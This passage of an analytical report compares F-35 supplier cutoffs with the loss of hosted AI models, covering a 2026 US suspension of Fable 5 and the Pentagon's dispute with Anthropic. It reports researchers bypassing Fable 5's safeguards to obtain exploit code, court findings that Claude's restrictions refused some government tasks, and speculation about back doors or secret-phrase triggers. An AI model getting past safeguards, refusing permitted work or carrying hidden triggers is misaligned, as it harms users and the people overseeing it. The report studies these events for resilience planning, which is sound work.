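Germany has kept its order for 35 F-35s. Its defense minister, Boris Pistorius, accepted the first in September 2026, according to ntv's *Pistorius sieht F-35 als Beginn einer neuen Ära für die Luftwaffe* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026) reports that he rejected fears that the purchase would make Germany dependent on the United States. But the broadcaster ZDF had examined the confidential contracts, and ZDFheute's *US-Rüstungsdeals* (2026) concluded that they left Germany even more exposed to the Trump administration. Germany may still order more F-35s, which Sprenger's *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes* (2026) describes as one alternative to the joint fighter project with France that collapsed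 in 2026. Germany also wants the F-35 to carry American nuclear bombs, and Bronk points out that this mission would depend entirely on the United States whatever aircraft flew it.

These decisions do not show that the fear was baseless. Buyers who had already committed had few good alternatives, and Portugal could take its time partly because it had signed nothing. The best time for a deployer to ask for protection against a cutoff is likewise before its service depends on the model.

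Israel is the only country to have negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN. It can also install its own software and carry out major maintenance independently. These terms remove several of the dependencies that worry other buyers, but Israel still needs spare parts from abroad, and the US Air Force lists it among the countries that pay for the American center that programs and tests mission data. Other buyers can't assume they would get the same terms, but Israel's arrangement shows that the dependence comes from contracts and policy as well as technology.

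### How often the United States has withdrawn support

In National Security Journal's *Europe Really Does Fear the Mythical F-35 Fighter ‘Kill-Switch’*, Andrew Latham, a professor of international relations, argues that history gives Europeans little reason to worry, because the United States almost always kept supporting the weapons it had sold to allies, even during serious political disputes. When Britain and France defied it in the Suez Crisis of 1956, it didn't withhold support for equipment already in service. The one exception he finds is the arms embargo that Congress imposed on Turkey after it intervened in Cyprus in 1974. The embargo disrupted the supply of spare parts, but the United States later lifted it to preserve NATO's unity.

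Latham adds that the fear is useful to European politicians who want to spend more on their own defense industries. Some evidence supports this. As the controversy grew in March 2025, French president Emmanuel Macron said that countries buying the F-35 should be offered the French Rafale instead.

Cutting off an ally would also harm the United States. Disrupting a country's F-35s through ALIS or ODIN would breach a contract, according to Trevithick and Rogoway, and could endanger the rest of the fleet. Every other customer would have a reason to buy from someone else, and European countries make about two-thirds of their defense purchases from American suppliers. Bronk adds that a cutoff in wartime would mean the United States was actively trying to stop an ally from defending itself, and almost any NATO member would then have far greater problems than its F-35s. He recommends that European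 countries keep buying the jet where they have no effective alternative.

These are good reasons to think that a deliberate cutoff of a close ally is unlikely, but the record Latham cites is less reassuring than he suggests. The embargo on Turkey left its air force without normal deliveries for more than three years. He also leaves out the US decision to expel Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019, mainly because it had bought Russian air-defense missiles. Turkey had already paid for jets and parts that it never received. This doesn't contradict his claim about weapons already in service, but it would still worry a country waiting for deliveries.

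Countries that were not allies when support ended provide the clearest evidence of what happens to the equipment. Iran had received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, after which the United States cut off spare parts and support. Iran still flew F-14s throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988 and kept some in service for decades afterward. Its mechanics took parts from grounded aircraft, and the government had other parts made at home or smuggled in. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the loss of logistical support effectively grounded the aircraft fleet when the United States withdrew in 2021.

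Latham says that neither case resembles a dispute between the United States and Europe. He is right about the politics, but a jet that lacks a working part can't fly, whatever the reason. The two outcomes probably differed so much because Iran had a stock of parts and trained mechanics, while the Afghan air force relied heavily on foreign contractors. An F-35 fleet would probably decline faster than Iran's F-14s did, because the F-14 didn't need a steady supply of American data or a US-controlled logistics network.

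The pause in support for Ukraine in March 2025 lasted only about a week, too short to show much about spare parts. Losing intelligence affects an army sooner, because it can't store next week's satellite images and starts to lose track of the enemy as soon as the images stop.

### Estimating useful time without the supplier

These cases suggest a practical method. For each thing the supplier provides, the buyer estimates how long the system could keep doing a particular job without it. If *T*₁ is the time for the first supply, *T*₂ the time for the second, and so on, and the job needs all of them, then losing them together leaves the system useful for at most

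*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ).

The true time may be shorter because one loss can make another worse. Without the logistics software, for example, mechanics may take longer to find the parts they still have.

The estimate is for a particular job, so one system can have several estimates. A jet hardly needs fresh mission data if it only escorts stray airliners, but it needs that data badly if it attacks modern air defenses.

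Suppose an air force has 24 working jets and needs at least 12. Each month, a tenth of the working jets develop a fault that requires a foreign part, and the air force has 12 of these parts in stock when the supplier stops deliveries. It uses 2.4 a month, so the stock lasts 5 months. After that, a tenth of the remaining jets are grounded each month, and the number falls to 12 after about 6.6 more months. The air force has enough working jets for almost a year. If the jets fly three times as much in a war and break down three times as often, it has enough for just under four months. Taking parts from grounded jets would extend both periods.

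The buyer should then compare *T* with *R*, the time it needs to get a replacement working. If *R* is longer, the buyer has no adequate service for a period of

*R* − *T*.

Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to create a credible force without the F-35. If its existing jets lasted one year, the gap would be nine years. If a provider withdraws a hosted model without notice, the model stops immediately, so *T* is zero and the gap is *R*. A hospital that could return to its old procedure within an hour would therefore be in a much better position than the air force.

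The table applies the method to a jet, a hosted model and a delivered model. The times are rough guesses, but precise enough to show which loss matters first.

| System | What the supplier stops providing | Useful time without it | What suffers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 | Mission data updates | Weeks in a war, perhaps years on routine patrols | Avoiding new air defenses |
| F-35 | Spare parts and outside repairs | Months, or less with heavy flying | The number of jets ready to fly |
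| Hosted model | Access to the model | None | The whole service |
| Delivered model | Newer versions | Months to years, depending on the task | Questions about recent developments |
| Delivered model | Security and safety fixes | Until attackers find a serious weakness | Resistance to misuse |

The comparison with a jet is weakest for a hosted model. The provider can stop answering requests, so it doesn't need a kill switch. The deployer has no stock of answers to use while it looks for a replacement, and it doesn't get the early warning that an air force gets when its first few jets become unusable. Useful time is also the wrong measure for a model that changes but keeps running. The provider can alter a hosted model overnight without the deployer's help, whereas a jet's software stays the same until somebody installs an update.

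Unlike a jet, a delivered model does not wear out. Its weights can answer a question as well in their tenth year as in their first, and the hospital can make exact copies of them for almost nothing. The chips that run the model will eventually fail, but the hospital can usually buy others that do the same job, whereas an F-35's sealed electronics have no such substitute.

The model does become outdated, however, and won't know about, for example, a drug that regulators approved after its training. The hospital can partly make up for this by using retrieval to give the model current guidelines, so it has more control over fresh information than an air force that relies on a laboratory in Florida. The hospital can do less about attackers who find ways around the old safeguards, unless it has specialists who can repair or replace those safeguards.

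Latham's argument that cutoffs are rare also applies less well to AI. If the United States grounded an ally's jets, it would break agreements with another government and alarm every other buyer. A provider risks much less by closing one hospital's account. A government may also cut off customers it has no dispute with, as the United States did when it forced the suspension of Fable 5.

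## Finding out who can cut off access

A deployer is less likely to be caught unprepared, as Fable 5's customers were in June 2026, if it lists everyone who could end or restrict its access to a model, ideally before it depends on that model.

### Drawing up the list

A hospital can start by tracing the path of a request and listing every company that has to keep working for an answer to arrive: the firm that sold it the software, the host, the provider and the owner of the data center. Next to each company, it lists the governments that can give that company orders and the creditors who could take control if the company stopped paying its debts. The hospital also lists its own government, which can order it to stop using a supplier.

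| Who | How they could cut off the hospital | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Closes the account, blocks a use or withdraws the model | Terms of service and usage policy |
| Host | Stops selling the model or suspends the account | The host's contract and its list of models for each region |
| Provider's government | Orders the provider to exclude some or all customers | Export-control law and any review of new models |
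| Hospital's own government | Forbids the hospital to use a supplier | Procurement, security and privacy rules |
| Creditors | Stop funding the service or sell the equipment it needs | Company accounts and public registers of secured debts |

The hospital should then find out how much notice each party that can cut off access would have to give, whether the hospital could ask for an exemption, and who else would lose access at the same time.

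Some names appear on every route to a model. Suppose a hospital buys one model through one host. Each year there is a 2% chance that the host lets it down and a 1% chance that the provider or its government withdraws the model everywhere. The hospital's yearly chance of losing the model is

1 − 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 3.0%.

If it adds a second host that fails independently of the first, the chance falls to

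1 − (1 − 0.02²) × 0.99 ≈ 1.04%.

A third host would barely help, because the 1% remains no matter how many hosts the hospital uses. The percentages are invented, but in June 2026 the US government did withdraw a model from every host at once.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

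At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. It was 11:21 p.m. in Paris, so a European hospital would have had to deal with the loss of access at the start of a weekend.

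The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. This made it much harder to obey than a ban on certain countries, because a provider can estimate where a request comes from but usually can't tell the user's nationality. In an Ohio hospital, the order would have barred a Canadian nurse from Fable 5 but not an American colleague at the same computer. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone from using Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

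An order against some customers can cut off all of them if the provider can't tell which customers it covers. Checking a short list of known organizations is easier. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export license (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In exchange, the company had agreed to look actively for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised only to restore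 their access as quickly as possible. Amazon's customers had gained extra time with Claude 3 Haiku when Anthropic retired it, but this time using a host meant a longer interruption.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, so few critical services could have relied on it. The episode is strong evidence of how quickly access can end, but it provides little evidence of how much a cutoff would harm an established service. The harm could have been far greater if the directive had also covered Anthropic's older models.

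### The argument over the bypass

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a weakness. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Amazon also hosts Anthropic's models, so a host can affect its customers' access without changing anything on its own servers.

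Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, developers could release almost no new models.

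Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models, considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. That would be better evidence if the center had published its own findings. But outsiders with the report could check the claim about other models fairly easily. Dozens of cybersecurity experts, including staff at Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz, also objected to the order, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

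The order is easier to defend as a precaution. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards, so an official who heard of one bypass might reasonably fear a worse one and want to stop access before investigating. City AM cites reports that the government originally wanted Anthropic to withdraw both models completely while officials assessed them. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it blocked nearly all biology questions at launch. But every known safeguard can be bypassed, so this reasoning could justify suspending almost any powerful model at any time.

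The administration had been feuding with Anthropic since the company tried to insist on limits to the military use of Claude, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the order was another attempt to hurt the company. The feud is only indirect evidence of why officials acted in June.

The disagreement arose partly because the industry had no common scale for rating how severe a bypass is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting one with four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the other two, because Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code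 and fix its flaws. A shared scale would help deployers only if governments also used it to decide when to act.

### What came back on July 1

Before the controls ended, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the user receives a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

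These false alarms are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who finds a small gap in the classifier may then reach only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic classes Amazon's technique as a minor bypass of this kind. It distinguishes minor bypasses from narrow ones, which unlock a particular harmful behavior, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviors. Fable 5 already had a much wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model. The new classifier closed a gap in that margin but also blocked more ordinary work.

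Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the increase in false alarms. A water company that had tested Fable 5 on June 10 to see whether it could check the company's control software would therefore have to repeat the tests and count how often its own work is diverted. A plan for interruptions should include time for this retesting after access returns.

The government also gained more influence over later changes. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to tell them promptly about serious bypasses of those safeguards. A foreign hospital that uses Claude now depends on safeguards that the US government helps test and shape.

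### Proof of dependence, or an overreaction?

Governments outside the United States took the suspension as a warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told Chan that losing advanced models could leave countries extremely vulnerable. The European Commission had proposed measures to support European AI earlier that month, so the suspension strengthened an existing campaign for technological sovereignty (a country's ability to use essential technology without another country's permission).

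The Next Web reported that Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused. At the G7 summit in France, leaders discussed letting a few "trusted partners" use the restricted models. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, cite diplomats who said that delegates had raised the idea mainly with Lutnick and that the partners could be countries or companies. A hospital might qualify through its country, but probably not by itself. The summit ended with a joint promise of closer cooperation on AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), but the G7 has no formal powers to enforce it.

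As the British debate continued over the summer, a House of Commons committee warned that the country's partners could cut off its access to AI "at the whim" (quoted in informationmatters, 2026, *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*). Having data centers at home offers only limited protection. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a parliamentary committee that Britain should seek bargaining power in parts of the AI supply chain rather than build all of it, because giving up the best models would weaken its security.

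According to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing frontier models would harm Britain's economy and security. Officials expected to finish within weeks. The Financial Times described the request for an assessment, not its results, so its report doesn't show how large the harm would be. A white paper from the University of Surrey recommended that Britain add the risk to its national risk registers and procurement terms, and that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. The last proposal fits what happened in June, because a provider can't promise to disobey its own government.

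Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans drew the wrong conclusion from the suspension. He describes it as a hasty response to a supposed bypass, made with the only tool the administration had. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could find ways that did less damage to America's most profitable companies. He still wants Washington to guarantee access, because fear of losing it is pushing Europe toward other suppliers, including cheap Chinese models that anyone can download.

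He is probably right that the United States did not intend to coerce Europe. But a hospital loses the model even if no one meant to harm it, and an accidental cutoff may be harder to predict. A government that wants to pressure an ally has to weigh the cost to its own companies and usually makes demands first, while officials worried about a security flaw may not think about foreign hospitals. The cost to American companies did not prevent this suspension, though it may have helped shorten it.

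Europe has not obtained the guarantee that Reiners recommends. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign a declaration on AI supply chains. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he returned without even an informal promise. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has dismissed Europe's pursuit of technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. Reiners objects that Helberg did not address Europe's reasons for pursuing it.

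### US policy in late 2026

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are no longer in effect, but the government has not published rules on when it might impose such controls again. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, explicitly stated that it did not create a mandatory licensing system for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power, to stop Anthropic.

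OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a formal order. On June 26, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad release about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after Anthropic's experience, no developer could treat such a request as truly voluntary.

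The June order also led to a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. The administration finalized it in August but had not released it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Reiners writes that US controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit. That fairly describes the government's growing role before models are released, but it can't refer to the order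 against Fable 5, which ended two weeks after the summit.

Many critics accept that a government sometimes needs to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic supports such a power if a law makes its use transparent and fair. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, concedes that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Those rules would give deployers a public reason for a sudden cutoff and some idea of how long it might last, but they would not prevent one.

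In both 2026 cases, the government restricted models that were new or not yet on sale, and customers could still use older ones. A hospital that chooses an established model may therefore be less exposed to this risk, though two cases are too few to rely on.

### Orders from the deployer's own government

A government can also cut off access by restricting customers. The Trump administration has fought in federal court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Such a designation is meant to keep a supplier out of defense work, so a military contractor could lose access to Claude while civilian customers kept it.

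A government's desire for sovereignty can also cut off access. Chan reports that France has begun requiring its civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service. If a government applied the same policy to AI, a public hospital could lose access to an American model because its own ministry feared that the US government might withdraw it. A planned replacement would still be much safer than a sudden cutoff if the ministry allowed enough time for testing.

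### When a provider turns a customer away

Commercial cutoffs usually affect fewer customers. News broke on August 1, 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said this violated its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI replied that comparing rival models was standard industry practice and helped improve safety. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

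A hospital that doesn't compete with a model provider can still lose access if its software supplier comes into conflict with that provider. In 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, which made a programming tool, after rumors that OpenAI might buy the company. A hospital whose record-keeping software ran on Claude could face the same problem if a rival of Anthropic bought the software firm. The hospital would have broken no rule and might not have a contract with Anthropic. It should ask its software supplier which models the product needs, and what would happen if the supplier changed owners or began to compete with the provider.

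### When a provider runs out of money

A provider in financial trouble may be unable to keep serving its customers even if it wants to. The software company Builder.ai entered insolvency proceedings in 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash, according to Internet Policy Review. A provider may promise a hospital reliable service in a contract, but the contract doesn't oblige the provider's lenders to fund that service.

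The provider's own accounts may not show every lender that matters, because a separate company often owns the data center and borrows to build it. One such company issued $27.3 billion of debt for a large campus in Louisiana that Meta will lease. The published terms cover how investors get their money back if the leases end, but do not establish whether services running there could continue.

The failures of two infrastructure companies show how much continued service depends on emergency funding. In October 2022, a court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, which served British public bodies. The government provided £20 million in working capital, and by February 2023 the customers had moved elsewhere, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services. Cyxtera, an American data-center operator, entered court-supervised restructuring in June 2023. Some of its lenders committed up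 to $200 million, and it reported that it kept running normally. Neither company developed AI models. A hospital whose model provider fails may find that its exported data is of little use without the model, and it would also have to test a replacement before using it to treat patients.

Internet Policy Review uses the term "continuity-funding gap" for the difference between the money needed to keep a service running, move it or close it safely and the money that someone can lawfully spend on it in time. Suppose a small medical AI company costs £300,000 a month to run, its customers need five months to move, and the official handling its insolvency can spend £900,000. The money runs out after three months, leaving a gap of £600,000. A rescue in the fourth month may be too late for a hospital that has already dismissed the staff who could do the work by hand.

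EU law deals with part of this problem. The Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers switch, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to have tested plans for leaving their technology suppliers. A hospital can voluntarily test its own plan by rehearsing a move. It can also ask a small supplier how many months of running costs it could cover if its lenders withdrew, and whether anyone else has a legal claim on that money.

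## Keeping a copy or a substitute the provider cannot reach

A hospital can arrange a backup to answer its requests when its usual model stops, even if it can't control the cause, such as US export policy or the provider's debts. The table shows four ways to do this, from least to most independent of the provider.

| Option | What the provider can still do | Main cost | Safety repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
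| Second provider | Change, restrict or withdraw its own model | Testing two models and adapting software to both | Arrive for each model separately |
| Dedicated deployment at a host | Stop licensing the model to the host | Reserved chips, busy or idle | Arrive, sometimes late |
| Delivered closed model | Refuse to supply the next version | A negotiated license, secure machines and specialists | Arrive only as a new version that the deployer installs |
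| Open weights on the deployer's machines | Stop publishing new versions | Machines and specialists | Nobody has to supply any |

### Two providers with a shared weakness

A second provider is usually the cheapest protection, because the hospital pays little for a model it rarely uses. Most of the work is in keeping that model ready. A prompt written for one model may get worse answers from another, so the hospital needs separate prompts and test results for each. The reserve model can also change without anyone at the hospital noticing. If the hospital sent 500 of its 10,000 daily requests to the reserve model, it would know that the connection worked, and its staff would be used to the answers.

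The hospital may still overestimate how much safety it has bought. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance per year of a long cutoff. If the two were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. But suppose half of each provider's risk comes from a cause that would stop both at once. That cause has a yearly chance of 0.5%, and each provider has another 0.5% from causes of its own. The chance of losing both is then about

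0.005 + 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.005025,

or 0.5%, which is fifty times higher. The second provider has halved the hospital's risk, when the hospital may have thought it was cutting the risk to a hundredth. In general, if each provider's yearly risk is *p* and a share *s* of it is common to both, the chance of losing both is about

*s·p* + ((1 − *s*)·*p*)².

Even if the providers share only a tenth of their risk, the result is 0.11%, about eleven times the figure for independent providers.

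Nobody knows the true value of *s*, but shared causes are easy to find. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, and in June 2026 the US government limited access to new models from two of them within two weeks. Two models may run on the same host or in the same data center. One provider's failure can also overload its rivals, because its customers all need a replacement on the same day. The rivals may then turn away new customers, as Google did with Gemini 2.5.

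A fairly unreliable reserve can therefore be better than a reliable one if it fails for different reasons than the main provider does. Suppose the hospital keeps its own copy of a model but doesn't maintain it very carefully, so it has a 3% chance of failing when needed. The chance of losing both the provider and the copy is 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.03%, about a seventeenth of the risk with two providers.

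### Reserving machines at a host

In a dedicated deployment, a host sets aside chips to run a model for one customer. This protects the hospital from other customers' demand and can prevent some routing errors, since the host has fewer places to send a request. The hospital pays for the chips all night even if its doctors mostly use them in the morning.

The provider can't easily interfere with such a deployment, but it still licenses the model to the host and can stop doing so. Amazon's customers kept access to Claude 3 Haiku longer than Anthropic's direct customers, but they eventually lost it too. Before signing, the hospital should ask who updates the safety classifier on its reserved machines. If the provider does, repairs and new restrictions will arrive together, while leaving updates to the host may delay both.

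### What Anthropic delivered to the Pentagon

Providers rarely give customers the weights of a closed model, because a customer might leak them or fail to protect them from theft. The US military's use of Claude is an exception, and it is unusually well documented because the two sides went to court over it.

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national security work, in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That July, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had no obvious substitute for Claude. At the height of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude was the only frontier system known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks,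 according to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to give in. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening both to treat the company as a security risk and to treat Claude as essential to national security. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months for agencies, like the Pentagon, that needed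 time to phase them out.

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, gave the official reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also warned that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or back doors.

Anthropic replied in sworn evidence that it had no means of doing this. Once it gives the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't log in, see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model is static, so it can't degrade by itself. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace it completely. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each replacement before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't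 block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing even the two disputed bans.

The government submitted nothing to rebut this evidence and later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had back-door access.

The same isolation also prevents the provider from repairing the model directly. If Anthropic discovered that Claude Gov gave dangerous advice, it couldn't fix the problem overnight, the way OpenAI partly did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. It would have to persuade the Pentagon to change the system prompt or to test and install a new model. It also couldn't detect misuse by monitoring traffic.

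In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government so that the agency's work could go ahead. A hospital would probably face refusals like these more often than a hostile shutdown, and it would want a supplier able to help.

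Few hospitals could get the arrangement the Pentagon had. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get security clearance for classified work. A hospital that wanted a closed model's weights would have to convince the provider that it could guard them equally well.

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each led to a separate case. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

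Lin wrote that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. That left only officials' distrust of Anthropic, based largely on its public statements. She noted that the government had not explained in its record why the Pentagon's own tests would miss drift or hidden biases. Officials had also not acted as if they feared the company. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close".

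In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when the supplier of an essential model keeps control over lawful uses of it. Her ruling left the second designation in place. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

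On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the second designation by 2 votes to 1. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the person need not have a bad motive. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a company that openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks may count as a risk. CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in the case, thinks the decision turns a defense against foreign spies into a way to pressure contractors.

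When Anthropic said it had no kill switch, the majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges were also concerned about the versions already in use. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail.

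Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On her reading, the law doesn't cover a company that states its restrictions openly and enforces them honestly, even if the company can shape the current or next version of its model. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

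The judges also differed about the motive for the designation. According to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority found no retaliation because the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed. Henderson didn't rule on that question. The two rulings can both stand on the definition of a supply chain risk, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

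On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

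### Who shapes the next version

The evidence about static copies is a good answer to Michael's fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a battle, but a weaker answer to Katsas's fear of an unexpected refusal, because a static copy includes whatever refusals the model's training produced. Testing can find the common ones. If a refusal affects one realistic prompt in 1,000, an army that tries 3,000 such prompts has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same test would almost certainly miss a refusal that only a secret phrase triggers. Any supplier's model could contain such a trigger, which is a reason to limit what every model may do without human supervision.

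The majority was right that an army can't keep one model forever, especially if its enemies are getting better ones. But shaping the next version gives a supplier much less power than a kill switch would, because the buyer can test the new version while the old one keeps working, and reject it. If the Pentagon needed six months to replace Claude and its existing copy stayed useful for a year, it would still have a working model throughout the switch.

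Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic acted as if the running copies of Claude were about to fail. The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, but it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, during an active military conflict. Anthropic offered to keep providing its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers.

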